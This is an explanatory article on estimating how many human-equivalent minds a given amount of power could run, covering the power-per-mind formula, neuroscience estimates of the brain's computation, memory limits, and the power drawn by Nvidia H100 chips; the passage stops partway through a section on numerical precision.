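# How many human-equivalent minds a given amount of power could run

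## What is counted and how the calculation works

The estimated number of human-equivalent minds that a given amount of power could run is that amount, such as one gigawatt or the whole world's electricity supply, divided by the power a computer would need to match one human mind working at human speed. Economists use the estimate to judge how large an AI workforce could grow, and philosophers use it to judge how many digital minds might one day have a claim to moral concern.

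Published estimates differ widely, even for the same machines. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated that OpenAI's chips could run about 7 million "digital workers" by one method and about 100,000 by another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 million to 200 million researchers for a single developer's computing power. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 100,000 to 10 million brains for the AI share of the world's data centres in 2024. The geometric midpoint of that worldwide range, about 1 million, is lower than Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million for OpenAI alone.

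Estimates vary partly because we don't know enough about the brain. The rest of the variation arises because authors mean different things by "equivalent" and use different conventions for speed and working hours, which are easy to overlook.

### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, roughly the amount needed to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. Epoch AI lists New Zealand's peak electricity demand as about 7 gigawatts, and 30 gigawatts would be around 90% of British generating capacity, according to its *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

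Energy statistics mostly use the terawatt-hour, the energy that a trillion watts deliver in one hour. One gigawatt running all year adds up to 8.76 terawatt-hours. *TokWatt* (2026) quotes the International Energy Agency's estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average draw of about 47 gigawatts.

*TokWatt* is a database of published figures on the energy used by AI inference. The figures are hard to compare because they cover different equipment (the chip, the server, or the building with its cooling) and use different units of output (a token, a response, or a task). Measurements of open models run from about 0.03 to 1.9 watt-hours per response, and modelled values for reasoning models reach tens of watt-hours. Converting these figures to power per mind requires assuming how many responses an hour amount to one person's thinking. At an arbitrary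 sixty an hour, the measured range becomes about 2 to 114 watts.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine does each second. The numbers can be stored with more or fewer bits, which is called their precision. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) points out that a chip can do more operations for the same energy at lower precision, but each operation contributes less to the program. A FLOP/s figure therefore means little unless the precision is also given.

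Inference is running a trained AI model. A language model processes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. It can be low for inference, partly because chips wait for data from memory. Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5% to 30% in its count of digital workers.

### The general formula

In its shortest form the calculation is one division:

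count = power ÷ power per mind

Power per mind is the facility power, meaning everything the data centre draws, that one human-equivalent mind needs at human speed. If a mind needs one kilowatt, a gigawatt runs a million of them. The kilowatt is an invented number, and nearly all the difficulty lies in replacing it with a real one. For that the formula has to open up:

count = facility power × share reaching the chips × operations per joule × utilisation ÷ operations per second per mind

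The values below are also invented, and they lead back to the same million.

| Term | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1 gigawatt | 10^9 watts |
| Share reaching the chips | one half | 5 × 10^8 watts |
| Operations per joule, at peak | 10^12 FLOP | 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 20% | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^6 minds |

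The third row converts watts into FLOP/s. A watt is a joule per second, so multiplying watts by operations per joule gives operations per second. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of the energy use of inference, uses the same step in the form throughput ÷ power = work ÷ energy. Time cancels, so output per second per watt equals output per joule. A data-centre operator can use tokens per second per watt to calculate how many average ChatGPT users a site's power budget can serve. The same calculation gives the number of minds when a person's thinking replaces a user's demand.

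Some of these terms affect the count much more than others. Estimates vary for the share of a facility's power that reaches the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get facility power, which makes the share 40%. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives about 60% for servers in data centres generally and about 75% in large sites built for AI, but servers also contain memory, storage and ordinary processors. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes that a facility draws 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, which makes the share 77%. Much of this disagreement is about which equipment to count with the chips, and even taken at face value it changes the count by less than a factor of two.

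The operations per second assumed for each mind can change the number of minds by a factor of thousands. Shiller illustrates the method with 10^24 FLOP/s of computing and 10^13 FLOP/s per mind, which gives 100 billion minds. Another example in the same report assumes 10^18 FLOP for each second of a mind's experience, and at that rate the same hardware would run a million. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the usual 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It then adds an error margin of two orders of magnitude in each direction. Using its central value of about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s in the table above would cut the million minds to roughly 3,000, with a range from about 30 to about 300,000.

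### Three meanings of "human-equivalent"

Brain-based counts of this sort compare computation, but the meaning of that comparison is not obvious, because the brain does not do arithmetic on stored numbers. *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses the analogy of someone who wants to build a bridge from bricks and knows only a steel one. That person can work out a number of bricks that would be enough, but the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear answer unless they specify what the equivalence is for.

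Carlsmith looks for an amount of computation that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform. A smaller amount might also be enough, and the machine need not work the way the brain does. Brain-equivalent compute here means the FLOP/s that someone assumes to be sufficient, given the right software. Dividing the available FLOP/s by this figure gives a brain-equivalent count. Evidence for the brain-equivalent figure has to come from neuroscience, and evidence for everything else in the calculation from measurements of chips. FLOP/s are only one of the resources a mind would need. A machine can have plenty of them and still lack enough memory, or fast enough access to it, to run the program.

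A much simpler calculation compares power alone. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so Powell, in *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, divides a data centre's 50 megawatts by 20 watts and gets 2.5 million brains. The same division gives 50 million for a gigawatt, regardless of what the power is used for. Powell offers the rule as a way to picture how much energy AI consumes, and it is sound for that purpose, since it requires only measurements of electricity use and the brain's metabolism. It estimates how many minds could run only if computers match the brain's efficiency, and the other terms of the formula are needed to establish whether they do. The invented figure of one kilowatt per mind is fifty times the power a brain uses.

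A work-equivalent count compares what AI systems produce with what people produce, without reference to the brain. Output is usually measured in tokens. Suppose a model needs a million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day, and each token takes one joule of facility energy (an invented figure). The model must then produce about 35 tokens a second to keep pace with the person, which takes about 35 watts. If the day's work needs ten million tokens, the power per mind is about 350 watts. Nobody has a settled figure for how many tokens a day's work needs. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a benchmark: whether future systems can stay around the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday.

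Here the evidence comes from timing people, counting the tokens that models use on the same tasks, and metering the servers. These measurements are more direct than anything neuroscience can offer, but they cover only tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI restricts its estimate of 7 million digital workers to such tasks and does not claim that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs. The number of tokens equivalent to a given amount of human work also varies by task. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model when Epoch AI made the estimate, translates text with far fewer tokens than human thinking speed would suggest, so the same chips might run different numbers of digital translators and programmers.

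Brain-equivalent and work-equivalent counts rest on largely separate evidence, so agreement between them would lend some support to both. When they disagree, as Epoch AI's two figures do, the reason may be that the brain needs less computation than is usually estimated or that the tasks use only a small part of what a brain can do, but the counts alone are not enough to determine which.

### Copies, speed and hours

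A mind that runs at ten times human speed needs ten times as many operations per second, so it counts as ten human-equivalent minds. A million minds at human speed therefore count the same as 100,000 minds at ten times human speed. This convention keeps the arithmetic simple and is roughly right for hardware, although it is sometimes harder to speed up one mind on a chip than to run several side by side.

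The number of minds does not determine how much they could achieve. If a research project would take one person ten years and each step depends on the one before, a single mind at ten times human speed would finish in a year, while ten copies at ordinary speed may need most of the decade. Chan and colleagues describe similar limits in AI research, where extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts and the most valuable work can be hard to divide. They also doubt that even a very large number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. Trading speed for copies does not account for this difference in ability.

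Comparing continuously running minds with a workforce requires an adjustment for working hours. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a machine that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. A million such minds would equal 4.2 million full-time workers. Comparisons with brains do not need this adjustment, because brains also run day and night.

The factor is easy to apply twice, because some published estimates already include part of it. Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues both divide a full day's output of tokens by the tokens that match an eight-hour working day, which builds in a factor of three. Weekends account for the remaining 1.4. Epoch AI's 7 million workers therefore correspond to about 2.3 million minds running at human speed at any one moment. Counted this way, the gap between its two methods shrinks from about seventyfold to a little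 over twentyfold, with the same assumptions about the brain.

The same hardware can serve more minds if each is active only part of the time. Shiller supposes that an AI companion would be active for six hours a week, so the capacity for one continuous mind could serve 28 companions if their hours never overlapped. He counts each companion as an individual, even where one model on one cluster of chips runs the conversations of a hundred companions. The number of individuals can therefore be far higher than the number of minds running at once, which is what power limits.

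### The software assumption

All of these counts describe hardware capacity, so "a million minds per gigawatt" means that a gigawatt could run a million minds if suitable software existed. Under the invented numbers above, a data centre running weather forecasts at 10^20 FLOP/s would have enough computing power for a million minds, even though it would contain none. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* likewise treats its totals as ceilings on physical capacity. Developers also need computing power to train a model before they can run it. The formula ignores training and gives every watt to inference, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted only about 44% of its computing capacity to running models.

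Work-equivalent counts depend on the same assumption, though less obviously. Chan and colleagues start from the tokens that existing models spend on research tasks and assume that an AI as good as a top researcher would need about as much computation per token as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as much, their estimate of 2 million to 200 million researchers would fall to 20,000 to 2 million on the same chips.

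## Estimates of the brain's computation from neuroscience

The number of brain-equivalents depends above all on the FLOP/s assumed for each mind. Researchers can't measure this figure directly, so they infer it from things they can measure, such as the brain's number of connections, its energy use, or the computing a program needs to do part of the brain's work. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations a second.

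Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed many of these estimates and made his own. A philosopher by training, he wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He warns that these experts may lean towards low figures. He used four methods: adding up the brain's signals, scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, deriving an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and comparing communication between neurons with communication inside computers.

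### Adding up the brain's signals

Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the cell's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the next neuron fires a spike too. Carlsmith's "mechanistic" method estimates the computation needed to model this process well enough to do what the brain does. It assumes that events inside a cell affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a program that reproduces the signals can leave out the rest.

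The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons (86 billion by the best available count), each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. How often a spike arrives at each synapse is harder to estimate. Several older estimates assume around 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of the energy that spikes require. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second, and that 1.8 a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often show faster firing, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

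Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate of neurons gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one FLOP, because the program only has to add the synapse's strength, or weight, to the receiving cell's voltage. The addition does not need high precision. One study found that a synapse's size can encode at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. This lower precision matters when comparing his totals with chip ratings for 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic.

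Real synapses are more complicated than this. The release of chemicals is partly random, and the effect on the next cell rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP per spike for that time course alone. Carlsmith takes 100 as his upper figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's and leaves room for other complications:

synaptic signalling = 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

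A model must also work out when each neuron fires. Since synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands, this might look like a small addition. But a synapse in this scheme costs nothing until a spike arrives, whereas a program may have to recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more. The cost then depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes:

| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
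|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the currents through the cell membrane | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 1 ms | about 10^10 | about 10^21 |

Carlsmith goes no further than the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and he thinks even they are more detailed than necessary. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the two-equation model, argued that it could reproduce the same range of firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a program could save more computation by collecting a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then calculating its output for the whole period at once. The deep network in the last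 row is discussed below, with the dispute about dendrites.

Learning requires further computation, and neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain does it. One classic rule, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two cells it joins, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. More elaborate models give every synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. But many of the physical changes are slow, which may reduce the computation needed. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or vanished over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, the same upper limit he uses for signalling, but ranks it among his largest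 uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain may also be tuning its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane), which are far more numerous than synapses.

All three parts come out at roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith gives as the range for the whole brain. The three ranges are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Carlsmith explains in a note that he started from one FLOP per spike and then checked what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. The older estimates that agree with each other are not independent either. Most multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate and differ mainly in the values they use, so a flaw in that approach would make all of those estimates wrong.

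### Spikes or time steps

Carlsmith counts synapse updates only when spikes arrive. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, a thousand to ten thousand times as many. He argues that nothing relevant happens at a synapse when no spike arrives, so good software and hardware could skip those updates. Existing machines often cannot skip them efficiently, but he regards that as an engineering problem.

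In a 2008 study, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the number of time steps in a simulation to estimate the computing required for whole brain emulation, meaning software that copies a brain in enough detail to behave as it does. Their estimates rise with the level of detail. They estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of the average activity of groups of neurons and 10^18 for one of individual spiking neurons. The estimate is 10^25 if the model also includes the concentrations of the chemicals involved in metabolism, 10^27 if it tracks the states of protein complexes, and 10^43 if it follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

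These estimates are rough, even for this subject. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons does not fit the method used in the rest of the list, because 10^15 components at 10 FLOP each, updated a thousand times a second, would require 10^19 FLOP/s. The estimates vary by 28 orders of magnitude depending on the level of detail, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not claim to know which level is right. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants placed the right level somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They had chosen to attend a workshop on copying brains, and a faithful copy may need details that a machine with the same abilities could do without.

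### Scaling up from the eye and from vision networks

The functional method avoids the question of detail by looking at what a piece of brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 on the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. The retina suits this method because researchers know its input (light falling on about 100 million receptor cells) and can record its output (spikes in about a million fibres leading to the brain). Moravec took the retina's function to be detecting edges and motion, which he thought a computer could do with 10^9 calculations a second. He multiplied this by 100,000 to get an estimate of 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

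Both steps are open to challenge. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in lighting, and signals when something expected fails to appear. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, the shorter account by Carlsmith (2020), gives scaling factors from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain.

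Using a different estimate for the retina changes the answer even more. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict the spikes that a retina sends to the brain, and Carlsmith estimates that such a network, enlarged to cover the whole retina, would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling this up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The two approaches' estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000, even though neuroscientists understand it better than most neural tissue. Carlsmith gives the higher figures little weight, because the networks may use far more computation than the task needs and he is unsure how that computation grows with the size of the image. Both approaches also scale up from the retina, which is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

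Carlsmith also tried the method on the visual cortex, where the comparison is with software that recognises objects in photographs. EfficientNet-B2, an image-classification network, needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, and at that speed the network uses 10^10 FLOP/s. Two guesses turn this into a figure for the brain. Suppose that the network would need 100 times more computation to be as good as a person, and that a person uses 1% of the visual cortex for the task. The visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

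10^10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

More generous guesses about the network lower this to 10^13, and harsher ones raise it to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls both inputs "very made-up" and uses the exercise only as a check on the mechanistic range. It suggests that the range is not far too low, because an estimate well beyond 10^17 requires assuming either that the network falls more than a thousandfold short of human vision or that recognising a picture takes only a minute part of the brain.

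### Energy and communication

The limit method estimates how much computing a perfectly efficient machine could do on the brain's 20 watts. Erasing a bit of information releases at least a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, so 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith converts this to about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erases 8 bits, and to about 10^19 FLOP/s if the arithmetic works as it does in today's digital circuits, which erase many more bits per operation.

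This is a firm ceiling only if the brain has to erase bits whenever it does the equivalent of one FLOP. It may not have to, and in theory a computer can do very complex calculations while erasing almost nothing. The case for the ceiling therefore rests on evidence that the brain is far less efficient than this. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit they handle. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second, which is similar to the mechanistic range. The similarity is only suggestive, since handling a bit and performing a FLOP are different things, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with a brain that does the equivalent of 10^21 FLOP/s.

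The communication method estimates the brain's computing from its internal traffic. It assumes that evolution, like engineers, balanced computing against communication sensibly, since a processor is of little use if data cannot reach it in time. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated this traffic using a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links of a network a machine can follow each second. Counting each spike that reaches a synapse as one link, it estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they followed, and at that ratio the brain would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

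Christiano made a similar comparison with a single chip, Nvidia's V100, and judged that the brain moves no more information than the chip. This suggests that the brain's computation is equivalent to the V100's capacity of 10^14 FLOP/s, or less. The method's estimates therefore differ by a factor of 100 to 3,000, depending on the machine chosen for comparison. Designers set a machine's ratio of computing to communication to suit their customers' work, and nobody has shown that the brain evolved the same ratio. Carlsmith discusses the method mostly to encourage others to develop it, and says he has not checked these estimates.

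### What the figure of 10^15 claims

Carlsmith thinks that a computer with suitable software would, more likely than not, need no more than 10^15 FLOP/s to match what the brain can do. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his own judgments, based mostly on the mechanistic method.

Later work often reduces this to a single number. *GATE*, a 2025 economic model, took 10^15 as the usual figure for the brain before adjusting it upwards. But "more likely than not" allows an almost 50% chance that 10^15 is too little, and the two statements together allow a 40% chance that the true requirement lies between 10^15 and 10^21. Dividing a data centre's FLOP/s by 10^15 therefore uses a figure near the middle of a very wide distribution.

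Carlsmith's claim is also about how much computation would be enough, and a smaller amount might be enough too. He thinks the reasons for going below his mechanistic range are stronger than the reasons for going above it. One reason for going below it is redundancy. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can largely describe the activity of a local network of several thousand neurons, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain averages over many of them. A program on a reliable computer might track those ten variables instead of each neuron.

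The mechanistic method could also greatly overestimate the computation of a V100, a chip whose capacity is known. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses and spikes could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way, but nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole arithmetic unit. Carlsmith adds that choosing the wrong level can also produce an estimate that is too low.

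### How much of the biology matters

The highest estimates come from people who think that much of the brain's computing happens inside its cells. Most of the argument is about dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs. Inputs that arrive close together in a dendrite can reinforce one another, and a branch can produce its own spikes. Simple models leave this out, because they treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. In one set of recordings from live animals, there were 5 to 10 times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body. Spikes use a lot of energy, so those in the dendrites presumably serve some function.

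Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, used findings of this kind in 2015 to estimate the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith lists among the highest of the earlier figures. Dettmers modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, which passes filters over its input, and he treated the result as a lower bound because it left out proteins and genes. Two assumptions raise the estimate. He assumed large filters, including one with 50,000 values for a Purkinje cell, which has around 100,000 inputs. He also attributed nearly all of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, the region at the back of the head where Purkinje cells are found. This second assumption is hard to accept. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but accounts for less than 10% of its energy use. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some of them reportedly have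 nearly normal intelligence, though other researchers dispute these reports.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London provided more direct evidence in a study published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2021. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its response millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide. Carlsmith used the preprint to estimate how much computation this network needs. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 milliseconds in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, each paired with an addition. The other six layers take 3.4 million more of these pairs. The total is roughly 10 million pairs per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

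Nearly all of this computation comes from modelling NMDA receptors, which respond both to a chemical signal and to the local voltage. When the researchers removed the currents through these receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it. The figure of 2 × 10^21 therefore assumes that the brain's abilities depend on fine details of what these receptors do, in every neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The experiment did not test that assumption, because it measured how hard the neuron model is to predict, and something can be hard to predict without computing anything useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his co-authors proposed a better test, which is to teach a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. They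 also said that a much smaller network might imitate the neuron model as well as theirs did. Their network already ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical model, so even this study found that much of the detail could be left out.

Other attempts to predict neurons' output have used much less computation. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues imitated another detailed neuron model with a two-layer network, which accounted for 94% of the variation in that model's output, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues got above 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one non-linear step to the total. These results are compatible with the later one, because the neurons, inputs and standards of accuracy differ. But they show how much of the computation goes into the last few percent of accuracy, and nobody knows whether the brain relies on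 those.

Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers at the time, gave a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own non-linear step before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a dendrite branches like a tree, it cannot have more of these steps than inputs, and even with one step per input, the total would be about 11 times as large as without them.

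The argument works if the program processes every input at every time step. It works less well with Carlsmith's own way of counting, in which a neuron whose 1,000 synapses each receive one spike a second needs only about one FLOP per millisecond. Having to recalculate 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond would raise that roughly 100-fold or 1,000-fold. Carlsmith acknowledges this and regards dendrites as the largest uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

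Researchers disagree less about whether the brain's other cells and signals matter than about how much computation they would take to model. Glia are cells that support neurons, and some of them clearly process information. In zebrafish, one type tracks whether the animal's efforts are succeeding and changes its behaviour if they are not. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so including them all would roughly double the total if each took as much computation to model as a neuron. That is a small change relative to an estimate that spans four orders of magnitude. Glia may also take less computation than neurons, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy. Neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical signals, would take even less, since a nerve ending may need some 400 spikes to release one packet. Direct electrical connections between neurons may be an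 exception. They act continuously, so a model might have to update them every millisecond, and they would then account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses.

Estimates for molecular processes depend on what counts as a computation. Upinder Bhalla, a neuroscientist who studies chemical signalling inside cells, has suggested that each neuron performs about a million chemical "computations" a second. If each is worth one FLOP, that comes to 10^17 FLOP a second for the whole brain, the top of Carlsmith's range. In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard treated individual proteins as processors and estimated 10^21 computations a second.

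These disagreements reflect different views about where the burden of proof lies. Some neuroscientists start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Anthony Zador, for example, told Carlsmith that very simple spiking neurons, or something like them, are probably adequate. Others start with the cell's full complexity and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying.

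Animal studies offer some support for both low and high estimates of the brain's FLOP/s. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions appears to use its intricate membrane chemistry to calculate logarithms and multiply, which a computer can do in a few operations. Support for high estimates comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of its connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. This failure shows how little a wiring diagram explains, but it is weaker evidence for high FLOP/s figures, because the modellers were held back by a lack of measurements of what the worm's cells do, rather than a lack of computing power. The successes with simple circuits are also limited evidence for low figures, since the circuits that people have managed to model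 may be the ones that were simple to begin with.

None of this excludes a figure of 10^21. But the arguments for that figure mostly show that neurons are complicated, while the number of minds depends on how much of that complexity a program would have to reproduce to do the same work. There is less evidence about this, and it tends to favour lower figures.

### Memory and bandwidth

FLOP/s figures also leave out memory, which Carlsmith accepts often limits brain modelling more than arithmetic does. For instance, Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his large simulation, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

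The storage a brain-like system needs is about as uncertain as its FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence for between 0.25 and 5 bits per synapse. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the weights alone would take about 3 to 600 terabytes, not counting a record of which neuron connects to which. Ten V100s would supply 10^15 FLOP/s, enough for the arithmetic. But if each chip held 100 gigabytes, storing the weights would take between 30 and 6,000 chips, and storing Izhikevich's 10,000 terabytes would take 100,000. A brain-equivalent count based on FLOP/s alone could therefore be too high by a factor of 3 to 600, or of 10,000 on Izhikevich's figure.

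The required bandwidth, or how fast data must move between memory and processor, also depends on whether the program updates synapses at each spike or at each time step. If it reads one byte for each spike that arrives, it must move 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second. In 2007, John Fiala estimated 256,000 terabytes a second for a program that updates every synapse every 10 milliseconds and stores the identity of each connection.

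Carlsmith replies that he set out to isolate one resource, arithmetic. He assumes that a machine has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, and asks how much arithmetic it must then do. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem, but as he says, his figures don't show that a particular computer could do what a brain does. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary computers keep memory and processing apart, whereas the brain stores what it knows in the same synapses that do the computing. Hardware that also combined the two would have less data to move.

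A thousand minds that run the same trained network can share one stored copy of its weights, so the storage needed per mind is small. Human brains could not share storage this way, because experience has changed each one differently. If the minds are to keep learning separately, as people do, each will need its own weights, or at least its own record of how they have changed.

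## What a gigawatt of current chips computes

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or almost 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain. If it is enough, one H100 at full speed counts as one mind, and a first estimate of how many minds a gigawatt could run is the number of H100s it can power.

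### Power per chip

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, roughly the most it can draw continuously. It sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and Nvidia's standard eight-chip server draws 1,275 watts per chip. Switches and other equipment outside the servers add about 14%. Cooling and losses in power conversion add the rest, which engineers express as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the power entering a building to the power reaching its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else:

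facility power per H100 = 1,275 watts × 1.14 × (1.2 to 1.4) = 1,740 to 2,030 watts

A gigawatt therefore runs about 490,000 to 570,000 H100s. An earlier formula from Epoch AI gives only 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or about 700,000 chips per gigawatt. It multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 to get the server's 1,275 watts per chip, then multiplies that by a PUE that averaged about 1.1 for AI data centres in 2025. The formula leaves out the equipment between servers and uses an average PUE, although a building needs enough power for its cooling on the hottest days. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of the same form with a multiplier of 2.03, which gives nearly 1.6 kilowatts. At a cautious round figure of 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips and provides 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

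These figures are for capacity, the most power a site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A one-gigawatt site would then use about 5 to 7 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 8.76 at full capacity.

### Precision

A 32-bit floating-point number uses one bit for its sign, 23 for its digits and 8 for an exponent that sets its size. Formats with 16, 8 or 4 bits store fewer digits, cover a smaller range of sizes, or both. Pilz and colleagues compare using fewer bits to writing $15 billion instead of $15,228,349,053.84.

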